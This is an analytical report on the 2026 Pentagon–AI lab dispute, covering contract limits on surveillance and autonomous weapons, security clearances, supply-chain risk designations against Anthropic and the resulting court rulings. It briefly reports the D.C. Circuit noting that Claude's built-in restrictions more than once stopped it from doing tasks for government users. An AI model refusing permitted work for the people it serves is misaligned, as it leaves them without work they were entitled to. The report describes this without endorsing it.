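OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to listed limits. The Pentagon may not use them to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this limit forbids only what another rule already forbids. The contract cites Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons.

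The first version of the surveillance limit had a similar weakness. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only as far as existing law did. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that agencies can legally buy huge amounts of data from brokers, and that using AI to analyse it may amount to mass surveillance.

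OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to their contract by 2 March. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S ...", a ban that covers personal data the government buys. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency need a separate agreement to use the system. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original text had left "legitimate questions unanswered".

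The new wording appears to forbid something the law allows, a kind of restriction the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. But the words "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" leave room for argument, for example over a broad search that includes Americans by accident.

Google agreed to looser terms in late April. Under the contract, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to Tom's Hardware. The contract also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon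 strike deal* (2026).

| Lab | Uses allowed | Known limits | Who controls the safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its position in February) | All lawful uses except two | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic trains the model but cannot monitor or interrupt its use |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require human control | OpenAI |
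| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" wording on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Google, which must adjust them on request |
| xAI | All lawful use | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### Whether the stated limits bind

A contractual limit constrains the Pentagon if it forbids something the law allows and if the lab can notice a breach and respond. Google's limits do poorly on this test because their wording, "should not", expresses a wish, and the clause on vetoes leaves Google little to enforce. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

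OpenAI is better placed than Anthropic was to notice a breach. It runs its models on cloud servers with classifiers (programs that flag or block forbidden requests), and its own security-cleared engineers work with the government. OpenAI says these measures give its agreement more guardrails than Anthropic's had. Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Both companies were defending their own choices, but OpenAI could at least block a request, which Anthropic could not.

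OpenAI also says that its contract locks in the laws and policies of early 2026, so that loosening a rule later would not widen what the Pentagon may do. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for the weapons directive, 25 January 2023, but none for "law, regulation, or Department policy". A government lawyer could read that phrase to mean whatever policy is in force at the time.

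This matters because President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, thinks the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

The President also told agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that national security staff depend on. A classifier that blocks a request arguably does this. If officials read the order literally, OpenAI may have to give up the protection it relies on most.

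The Pentagon has also tried to change how a model behaves. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers that called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had removed it. The Pentagon said no current contract with OpenAI contains the wording.

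However, it is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the term. According to a Chinese summary of the reporting, 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), the request for the papers had excluded drafts, and a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was a signed contract in force, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for the term.

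A lab that discovers a breach can end its contract, and OpenAI says it could do so. But it would first have to consider what happened to Anthropic.

### What the threat of termination can win

The prospect of losing the business may have been enough to make Anthropic give up most of its restrictions, since nothing in the court record indicates that anyone had yet mentioned a supply-chain designation.

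The Pentagon could not get Anthropic to drop the last two restrictions by threatening to end its contract. Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude, and such a threat has little force against a supplier that is willing to leave. This probably explains why Hegseth turned to larger penalties on 24 February.

The other labs' agreements are weaker evidence of leverage than they look. xAI accepted the clause before the government punished anyone, but nothing suggests that it had wanted restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed after the President had denounced Anthropic, so they had more to fear than a lost contract. Google could also still refuse some military work. It withdrew from a $100 million drone-swarm competition in February, after an internal ethics review, and won its classified deal two months later. The Pentagon seems to object less when a supplier declines a project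 than when it restricts a product already in use.

Trump's June memorandum makes termination a bigger threat. It directs national security agencies to end contracts, "for default or for convenience", with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, even if those companies are only subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* links the directive to the Anthropic dispute and describes it as an attempt to prevent a repeat. A lab that refuses one agency's terms now risks losing work with several, though that work would still be a small share of Anthropic's revenue.

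With several suppliers competing, the Pentagon can get the clause it wants by replacing a lab that refuses rather than persuading that lab. The clause also covers only the government's own use. Anthropic already had separate rules for military and commercial customers, so it could have conceded everything in February without changing its policy for anyone else.

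## Security clearances and system approvals

Even after a lab and the Pentagon agree on contract terms, the lab cannot work with classified information until officials have granted the company a facility clearance, given its staff personal clearances and approved its computer systems. Cloud systems need approval through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, and those that handle military data also need a Pentagon rating called an Impact Level.

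| Permission | Who grants it | How long it takes | Who can withdraw it | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Usually the Pentagon's security agency, DCSA | No official average; 18 months for Anthropic | The same agency | All the company's classified work |
| Personal clearance | For contractors' staff, usually DCSA | Recently about eight months for Top Secret | DCSA, the head of an agency or the president | That person's access to secrets |
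| FedRAMP authorisation | A federal agency or the FedRAMP office in the GSA | Weeks to more than a year | The agency for its own use, the FedRAMP office for the general listing | Civilian agencies' use of the system |
| Impact Level | The Pentagon's information systems agency | Often many months | The same agency | Pentagon use at that level of sensitivity |

### How a company gets and keeps a facility clearance

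A lab can get a facility clearance only if a government office or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then checks that the lab needs secret information to perform a classified contract. A weak case for that need is a common reason for rejection, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from a recruitment site for cleared workers. The guide also quotes the agency on timing: "DCSA is unable to provide a timeline due to many variables."

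The company's senior managers need clearances too. *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* explains that their applications are separate from the company's, and that nobody gets access until both are approved. Officials could therefore block a whole company by refusing to clear its most senior manager. A company can get around this by putting its government work in a subsidiary with its own managers. According to the law-firm guide Cooley GO, some companies set up subsidiaries only for US government business, which can reduce the administrative burden of getting a clearance.

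DCSA keeps inspecting companies after clearing them. If it finds a serious problem, it can revoke the clearance or "invalidate" it, which stops the company from receiving new classified material or bidding for new classified contracts until it fixes the problem. Because a clearance depends on a continuing need for access to classified information, DCSA can also close it once the classified work ends, without alleging wrongdoing.

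### What happened to Anthropic's clearance

The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that DCSA gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the company's bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare were already in force. This is some evidence that the Pentagon did not then consider the bans a security problem. But the vetting mainly concerns foreign control and whether a company can protect secrets, so the clearance was not an endorsement of the bans.

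The clearances appear to have survived the break in February 2026, at least at first. Anthropic filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) on 9 March, five days after it received notice of its designation as a supply-chain risk. The complaint says that staff clearances "remain in place today". The statement does not mention the facility clearance, but without it, staff could not have used their own clearances for Anthropic's classified work.

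There is no public report that DCSA later withdrew the facility clearance, but the clearance's current status is not public either. The Pentagon's plan to move all its classified work off Claude by October may have removed the justification for the clearance. Another agency's work could still justify it, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model by April.

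No frontier lab is publicly known to have lost a facility clearance, or its staff's personal clearances, as a punishment.

According to the account in the court record, Hegseth did not threaten Anthropic's clearances at the meeting on 24 February. This was probably because the company could hardly have supported a model on classified networks without cleared staff, and his order of 27 February told it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Revoking the clearances would also have added little to the penalty, since the Pentagon was already removing Claude.

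### Foreign investors

A company cannot hold a facility clearance if foreigners have too much power over it. According to DCSA's page *Companies in Mitigation Process*, the test is whether there is a reasonable basis to conclude that "foreign dominance" over the company's management may harm its classified work. Officials call the subject foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI).

The company has to fill in a form about its foreign ties, which asks, for example, whether any foreign investor owns 5 percent or more of its shares, whether any directors are foreign citizens and how much of its revenue comes from abroad. A "yes" leads to a negotiation over safeguards rather than disqualification, and the safeguards depend on how much power the foreigners have. For a small shareholder with no right to choose a director, a board resolution to keep that shareholder away from classified information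 may be enough. A foreign company that owns the whole business may have to hand its voting rights to American citizens whom the government has approved.

Frontier labs raise more money than American investors alone have been willing to provide. The Japanese group SoftBank owns roughly a tenth of OpenAI, and state-backed Gulf funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A company with a security clearance has to report important changes in its foreign ties, so a large new foreign investment can reopen the question of foreign influence. An official who wanted to press a lab could delay approving safeguards against that influence, or ask for stricter ones, just as the lab was trying to raise money. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a frontier lab, but it would be hard to detect because an official who was only being cautious might also take a long time.

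### Foreign-born researchers

Only American citizens can hold a personal clearance. Naturalised citizens are eligible, though investigators look closely at their relatives and property abroad. Foreigners can sometimes get limited access to particular information, but not at the Top Secret level. A lab that recruits worldwide therefore has many researchers who cannot join its most secret projects.

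The Pentagon used this against Anthropic in court. In a March 2026 declaration, Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, argued that Anthropic's foreign employees increased the risk from adversaries. He cited its Chinese staff and China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese citizens to assist the country's intelligence services. According to Shopifreaks' *Pentagon flags Anthropic’s foreign workforce as a national security risk* (2026), he added that other labs' foreign staff were less of a problem because their leaders had behaved in a "consistently responsible and trustworthy" way.

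Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied that its staff go through the government's clearance vetting. He added that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company where cleared staff had developed models for classified use, as AIChief reported. This answers only part of Michael's argument, because vetting covers the people who work on secret projects, and many others help build the underlying model without ever needing a clearance.

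But Michael's comparison also has a weakness. If Chinese law can force a researcher to spy, it can do so whether or not the researcher's chief executive gets on with the Pentagon. Good leaders might reduce the risk by running tighter internal security, but showing this would require evidence about security rather than trust. A standard that depends on officials' opinion of a lab's leaders gives the leaders a reason to stay on good terms with those officials.

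Officials can also restrict foreign researchers without using the clearance system. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and that the company took both offline. An order like this could stop a lab's foreign staff from working on a model they helped build.

### Approval of computer systems

FedRAMP lets agencies share the work of checking a cloud service's security. Its three main levels, Low, Moderate and High, are based on how much damage a breach would do. The Pentagon's Impact Levels add military requirements. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information up to Secret.

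In June 2025 Claude received FedRAMP High authorisation and approval for Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest available for unclassified work. A lab can save a lot of time by running its model inside a cloud provider's approved system instead of building its own. But the lab then depends on the approval of the provider's system as well as on the government's opinion of the model.

These approvals do not oblige anyone to use the product. Each agency still decides what to allow on its own network, so it can refuse a lab's product even if the FedRAMP authorisation remains in place. On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model, saying that its use was "strictly prohibited".

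In August the California court held that the commission and seven other civilian agencies had acted unlawfully because they were carrying out an order that punished Anthropic for its speech. The government had argued that they were merely choosing software. The judge was therefore willing to examine why agencies had rejected a system, which judges are much more reluctant to do when officials reject a person.

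### Why courts rarely review clearance decisions

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a naval base in Washington state that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, and he lost his job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review whether the refusal was justified.

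The Court reasoned that the president's power to control secrets comes from his role as commander in chief and does not depend on Congress. Officials deciding on a clearance have to predict whether someone might leak secrets, not prove that the person already has, and the Court thought outsiders were badly placed to second-guess that prediction. In the Court's view, nobody has a right to a clearance. Officials should grant one only when doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security, so any doubt counts against the applicant.

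Someone who loses a clearance may still have some protection. Contractors' employees can normally see the reasons and ask for a hearing, but the executive branch makes the final decision. In *Egan*, the Court said that Congress could provide for outside review. A few months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, it allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out.

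Judges disagree about how these two cases fit together. Suppose officials revoke an engineer's clearance a week after she criticises the president. Under *Egan*, the court cannot consider a claim that she is trustworthy. If she claims instead that officials were punishing her for speaking, some judges will hear the case, but others will refuse because deciding whether the official reason was genuine means examining the security judgement itself.

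This makes it tempting for officials to threaten a clearance. In the yield rule, p is high because officials can act fast and expect little trouble from the courts.

### The law firms

President Trump tested the limits of this power in March and April 2025 with orders against five large law firms, mostly because they had employed or represented his opponents. The orders required agencies to suspend the clearances of everyone at each firm while they reviewed whether access was in the national interest. They also restricted the firms' entry to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts.

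One of the five, Paul Weiss, reached a deal within a week. It promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported, and the president withdrew the order. Eight other firms, anticipating orders, made deals before receiving any. The nine firms together promised about $940 million of work.

The other four firms sued, and all won in the federal district court in Washington in May and June 2025. They were Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, Susman Godfrey and WilmerHale, which now represents Anthropic against the Pentagon. The judges found that the orders punished the firms for their clients and opinions, and they struck down the clearance provisions along with the rest of the orders. *Egan* protects a judgement about whether a particular person can keep secrets, and nobody had made individual judgements about the hundreds of lawyers affected.

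In December 2025 another judge in Washington applied similar reasoning to one person, Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and whose clearance the president had revoked by name. The government appealed in all of these cases, and a district judge's ruling does not bind other judges. Officials could also avoid the defect by reviewing people individually and giving a security reason for each decision, and those decisions would be much harder to challenge.

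The law firms that settled did so mainly because of the threat to their clients, rather than to keep their clearances. Paul Weiss's chairman told staff that the order could have destroyed the firm, because clients would leave a firm that the administration regarded as an enemy.

### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

The action against Chris Krebs is closer to what a lab might face. Krebs ran the government's cybersecurity agency until November 2020, when President Trump dismissed him for saying the presidential election had been secure. In April 2025 Trump revoked Krebs's clearance, ordered an investigation of Krebs's time in office and suspended the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs then worked.

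SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business, but its share price fell. Krebs resigned a week later, saying that the decision was his own and that he wanted to fight the matter outside the company. SentinelOne did not challenge the suspension in court that year.

If the government wanted to separate Krebs from his employer, it succeeded while giving up almost nothing. The suspended clearances probably mattered less than the message that the president was hostile to any company that employed him. A lab with a prominent critic on its staff could also have to choose between keeping that person and avoiding the president's hostility. But Krebs described his resignation as voluntary, and one resignation is not enough evidence to tell how a lab would respond to a demand about its models.

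### Weapons testing and threat information

A lab that earns little from classified work might be hurt most by losing government help with safety. Labs want to know whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but they cannot easily find out alone because many of the correct answers are classified. If Claude described how to shape a bomb's core, an uncleared researcher could not legally check whether the design would work.

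Anthropic began testing a model with the Energy Department in a Top Secret setting in 2024, and says it was the first frontier lab to do so. The department's nuclear weapons agency later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could use outside secret facilities. Anthropic used the list to build a program that distinguishes dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. The company reported 96 percent accuracy in early tests.

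On 2 March 2026 the same agency issued "stop-work" orders to Anthropic and told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used the company's models. It is unclear whether this included the joint weapons testing. The court's injunction later that month suspended the order the agency was following.

Cleared staff can also receive warnings about foreign hackers, including which group is trying to steal a lab's models and how it usually gets in. Officials can remove the secret details and share some of this with uncleared companies, but that takes time and may leave out what a security team most needs.

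These losses would be hard to make up where nuclear weapons are concerned, because only governments have the secret data. They would be smaller for biological weapons, where much of the relevant science is public and labs can hire private experts. If the government ended joint testing to punish a lab, it would lose something too, because the lab could still release its models and officials would know less about what those models could do.

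## Supply-chain risk designations

A lab that loses a contract or a clearance loses government business. A supply-chain risk designation can also drive away private customers, because many of them sell to the government and have to keep the designated company out of that work. Hegseth designated Anthropic twice on 3 March 2026, under two statutes with similar wording.

### Section 3252 and Section 4713

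Congress passed the first version of Section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that the global market in information technology left military systems open to attack. The Senate's report on the bill described suppliers introducing counterfeit or malicious code. In 2018 Congress passed Section 4713, which gives every executive agency a similar power.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The heads of the Pentagon, Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
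| Whose acts count as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Officials who act first | Procurement or other relevant officials, whom the secretary must consult | The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, who must jointly recommend it |
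| Notice to the supplier | None | Notice and 30 days to respond, though both can come later in an urgent case |
| Notice to Congress | Yes, with a discussion of less intrusive measures | The same |
| Contracts covered | Those for national security systems and their components | Those for almost any information technology, including cloud services |
| Expiry | None | 31 December 2033 |

Congress loosened Section 3252 in 2024. Until then, the law required two senior officials to jointly recommend a designation, based on a risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence chief. The Pentagon's regulations still require this.

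The statutes also define the risk differently. Section 3252 of the U.S. Code covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system. Section 4713 adds the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

Anthropic argues that Section 4713 is aimed at hostile saboteurs. The D.C. Circuit's majority disagreed in September, holding that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. In dissent, Judge Henderson warned that on this reading a contractor becomes a risk whenever it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. OpenAI might then qualify too, because its classifiers can block a request from a military user.

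Both statutes work only through government purchasing. Officials can refuse to buy from a supplier, or tell a contractor not to use that supplier as a subcontractor on a government contract. Neither statute lets them decide what the contractor buys for its other work. A designation under Section 4713 binds only the agency that makes it. Excluding a company from the whole government requires a separate order, and the administration had not issued one against Anthropic by April, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026).

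### From the posts to the removal order

In a post on 27 February, President Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that time. In another post, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He said no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", and called the decision final.

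The Pentagon had not yet produced a risk assessment. Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Amodei, supplied one in a four-page memorandum dated Monday 2 March. The only earlier document in the Pentagon's record is a vendor's preliminary report on Anthropic, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum.

The memorandum argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael wrote that the risk had grown in stages as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, used the negotiations for publicity and questioned how the military had used Claude.

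Anthropic replied in court that it cannot reach or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon's concern more weight, noting that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

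The same official negotiated the contract and assessed the risk, which matters for leverage. Michael said that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025, and he may have known the subject best. But Anthropic had refused the terms he proposed, and his dual role made it easy to treat a refusal as a security risk.

Two senior officials endorsed the memorandum, and Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March. Anthropic received a letter under each statute the next day. The designations took effect immediately and had no end date.

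Section 4713 would normally have given Anthropic 30 days to respond before a decision. Hegseth used the exception for urgent cases, which Anthropic says did not apply. The company received the full Section 4713 determination on 19 March, ten days after it had sued. In early June, it learned of the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration, and the exclusion stayed in force.

The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks". The US District Court for the Northern District of California dates this order to 5 March (some other accounts give 6 March), which puts the deadline at the start of September. The order also required officials to write the prohibition into current and future contracts with defence suppliers.

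### Three versions of the ban

The three versions were Hegseth's post, the letters, and the interpretation that government lawyers gave in court. The table applies each to four cases. The last two columns concern only Section 3252.

| Activity | Hegseth's post | Section 3252 letter | Government lawyers' reading of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company that serves the Pentagon rents computers to Anthropic | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
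| An aircraft maker's engineers use Claude on a civilian plane | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A contractor uses an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a weapon | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed, unless the Pentagon separately forbids it |
| A contractor hires Anthropic as a subcontractor on a national security system | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Hegseth's post would have done enormous damage if he had enforced it literally. Amazon and Google each own at least a tenth of Anthropic and rent it computing power, and both sell to the Pentagon, so they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Full enforcement was less likely because the Pentagon needs both companies.

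The government has restricted contractors' private business before. In 2018 Congress barred government contractors from using certain telecommunications equipment, including Huawei's, even in work unrelated to the government. But that rule was a statute, and the law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* found no comparable basis for Hegseth's ban. Government lawyers later conceded that the ban had no statutory basis.

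They still would not agree to a court order against it and said that the Pentagon "will take action as needed". Hegseth had not withdrawn the post by late August. The California judge, Rita Lin, pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the post quietly by giving future contracts to companies that had dropped Anthropic.

The letters were much narrower. The letter under Section 3252 excluded Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts involving national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding troops. Pentagon regulations exempt equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally, so it was unclear whether a programmer could use Claude as an everyday tool on such a contract.

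According to Wiley, government lawyers told Judge Lin that the designation applied only if Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on the particular project, and that contractors could keep using Claude for all their non-Pentagon work.

These assurances did not settle what Section 4713 forbids. The statute covers products with embedded information technology and some contractors' own systems if they process sensitive government information. A contractor that had removed Claude from its classified work could therefore still fall under the statute if it used Claude elsewhere.

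### What civilian agencies did

The letters did not bind civilian agencies, because Hegseth's authority under both statutes extends only to the Pentagon. But many agencies acted on the president's post within hours or days, without making their own findings about risk.

On the evening of 27 February the GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, an AI service it runs for other agencies. It also announced that it was removing the company from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue through which agencies buy products on terms the GSA has already negotiated. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day.

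On 3 March the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access "until further guidance". Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks for all staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees public share sales, told staff to "pull Claude off the website". Anthropic conceded, however, that it had no evidence of any action by the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve's board or the National Endowment for the Arts.

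The GSA restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, the day after Judge Lin's injunction took effect. Agencies can cut off a supplier very quickly, but a court can make them restore it almost as fast, at least when they have only switched its software off. A team that has moved its work to a rival's model is less likely to return.

### How the loss spreads to private customers

A contractor may drop a designated lab even where the law allows the contractor to keep using its products. Suppose an engineering firm makes $50 million a year in profit from Pentagon work and spends $2 million a year on Claude, of which only $100,000 is for Pentagon projects. The firm could legally keep Claude for everything else.

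But the firm would have to find every place where its staff use Claude and prove to the Pentagon that none of them matters. It also fears that officials will hold any remaining tie against it. If replacing Claude everywhere costs $1 million, the firm should do it once it thinks keeping Claude brings more than a 2 percent chance of losing a year's Pentagon profit. Anthropic then loses $2 million in sales because of a rule that covers only $100,000 of them.

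Vague rules make this worse because the firm cannot rule out the broadest interpretation. In early March, the law firm Venable warned contractors that the government might tell them to cut ties with Anthropic on government work and "potentially even commercial work". Several other law firms advised clients to reconsider their relationship with the company. The government did not give its narrower reading until later that month.

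By then, defence contractors had begun to review their use of Claude, and many were looking to end it. The effect went beyond defence, as an Anthropic partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than one hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic expressing what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Their inquiries don't show that they cancelled, however, and they may well have stayed.

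The dispute also harmed companies that had no part in it. Trade associations told Judge Lin of terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said that some members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Four associations, including CCIA, argued in the *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) that this harm had no justified connection to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Their members also feared that officials could treat them the same way. Seeing Anthropic treated this way may have warned other labs more effectively than any private message from officials could have.

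### The forecast losses and the later revenue

Anthropic told the California court that if the designation and the business restrictions stood in full, it expected revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon to fall by 50 to 100 percent. In that case, it expected its total 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

Anthropic made these forecasts while seeking an injunction, so it had a reason to make them large. The government argued that Anthropic's business was growing, but did not offer evidence against the forecasts.

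Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, according to its prospectus. This does not refute Anthropic's forecast, which was for revenue under the full restrictions, because the injunction suspended both posts and the Section 3252 designation from 2 April. Judge Lin gave the later figures little weight for that reason.

However, the injunction did not cover the Section 4713 designation. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend that designation in April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. This growth therefore came while the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic under one of the two statutes, which is fairly good evidence that a narrow exclusion does little harm to a lab with strong private demand. The forecast of billions probably depended on customers obeying Hegseth's post,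 or fearing that they might have to.

The figures cannot show the effect of the D.C. Circuit's 25 September ruling, because the third quarter ended five days later. Some contractors may have waited for that ruling before deciding whether to drop Claude. Anthropic's fourth-quarter accounts will be a better test.

### The designation in the yield rule

Anthropic did not say how many billions it meant. If it meant $3 billion, the loss would be about 6 percent of its expected 2026 revenue of $50.2 billion, compared with 1 percent for all the public-sector sales it had expected in March. If the whole $3 billion came from defence-related customers cutting their spending by 50 to 100 percent, those customers would otherwise have spent $3 billion to $6 billion with Anthropic, six to twelve times what it expected to sell to governments directly.

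In February, the wide ban was far from certain to take hold. Contractors might ignore it, or a court might block it. Let q be the chance that it takes full effect, and suppose that Anthropic loses its $500 million of public-sector sales in any case. Its expected loss from refusing, in millions of dollars, is then:

3,000q + 500(1 − q)

| Chance that the wide ban takes full effect (q) | Expected loss | Share of 2026 revenue |
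|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500m | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | $750m | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | $1,125m | 2.2% |
| 1 | $3,000m | 6.0% |

Even a one-in-four chance more than doubles the cost of refusing. Hegseth could therefore raise the pressure considerably with a threat he might have no legal power to carry out, if enough customers took it seriously.

Anthropic refused anyway, perhaps because it valued its two restrictions at more than these sums or because it thought q was low. Its public statement right after Hegseth's post is some separate evidence for a low q. The company said that a designation under Section 3252 could not affect how contractors use Claude for other customers, but it was also trying to reassure those customers.

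Some other labs would find the same threat harder to resist. A lab that sold mainly to defence contractors could lose most of its revenue, and one with little cash might fail before a court ruled.

The D.C. Circuit's decision makes the threat of a narrow designation more credible to any lab, because the Pentagon has now carried one out and won. The decision does not give the Pentagon legal authority for the wide ban, which could do much more damage.

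## What the courts allow the government to do to a supplier that refuses

The government may stop buying from a lab that rejects its terms. Anthropic accepts this, and so does Judge Rita Lin, who ruled in its favour in California. The litigation is about how much further officials may go, and two federal courts ruled differently within a month in 2026. On 27 August, Lin struck down Anthropic's designation under Section 3252 and blocked the bans that President Trump and Hegseth had announced in posts. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under Section 4713.

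### Speech, due process and agency decisions

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for speech on matters of public concern. Keen Umbehr, who hauled rubbish for a Kansas county, had criticised its commissioners in the local press, and he sued after they voted to end his contract. The government still wins such a case if it would have ended the contract anyway, or if its interest in running the service well outweighs the contractor's interest in speaking. The Court left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection.

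In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech on their behalf. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that a New York insurance regulator had urged insurers to drop it and had offered one insurer leniency on unrelated violations if it complied.

The Fifth Amendment adds a right to due process. A company has no right to a government contract, but it may have a right to be heard before officials both publicly brand it as dangerous and take away its chance to compete. Lawyers call this combination "stigma-plus". The Supreme Court applied the idea in 1971 to a Wisconsin law that let officials post the names of heavy drinkers and forbid anyone to sell them liquor. On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied it to Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company".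 The court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond, but left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges also set aside agency decisions that go beyond what a statute allows, skip a required step or lack a reasoned explanation. They usually defer to officials' predictions about national security, but they need not accept an invented reason. A company that wins under the Act gets the decision lifted but no money for the sales it lost in the meantime.

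### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Judge Lin of the Northern District of California decided *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could have.

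Government lawyers argued that the case was a contract dispute and did not involve speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had explained to officials and the public why military AI needs limits, which is a matter of public concern even when raised in a negotiation. She relied largely on the government's own words as evidence of its motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason its risk had grown.

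The government's best reply was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin pointed out that the two restrictions had been in force for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. She also noted that the government now said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. She inferred from this that signing on 27 February would not have saved Anthropic.

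That last inference is debatable. Hegseth had threatened to designate Anthropic if it refused, which implied that he would not if it agreed. Officials might also have worried less about secret changes by a company that had just accepted their terms.

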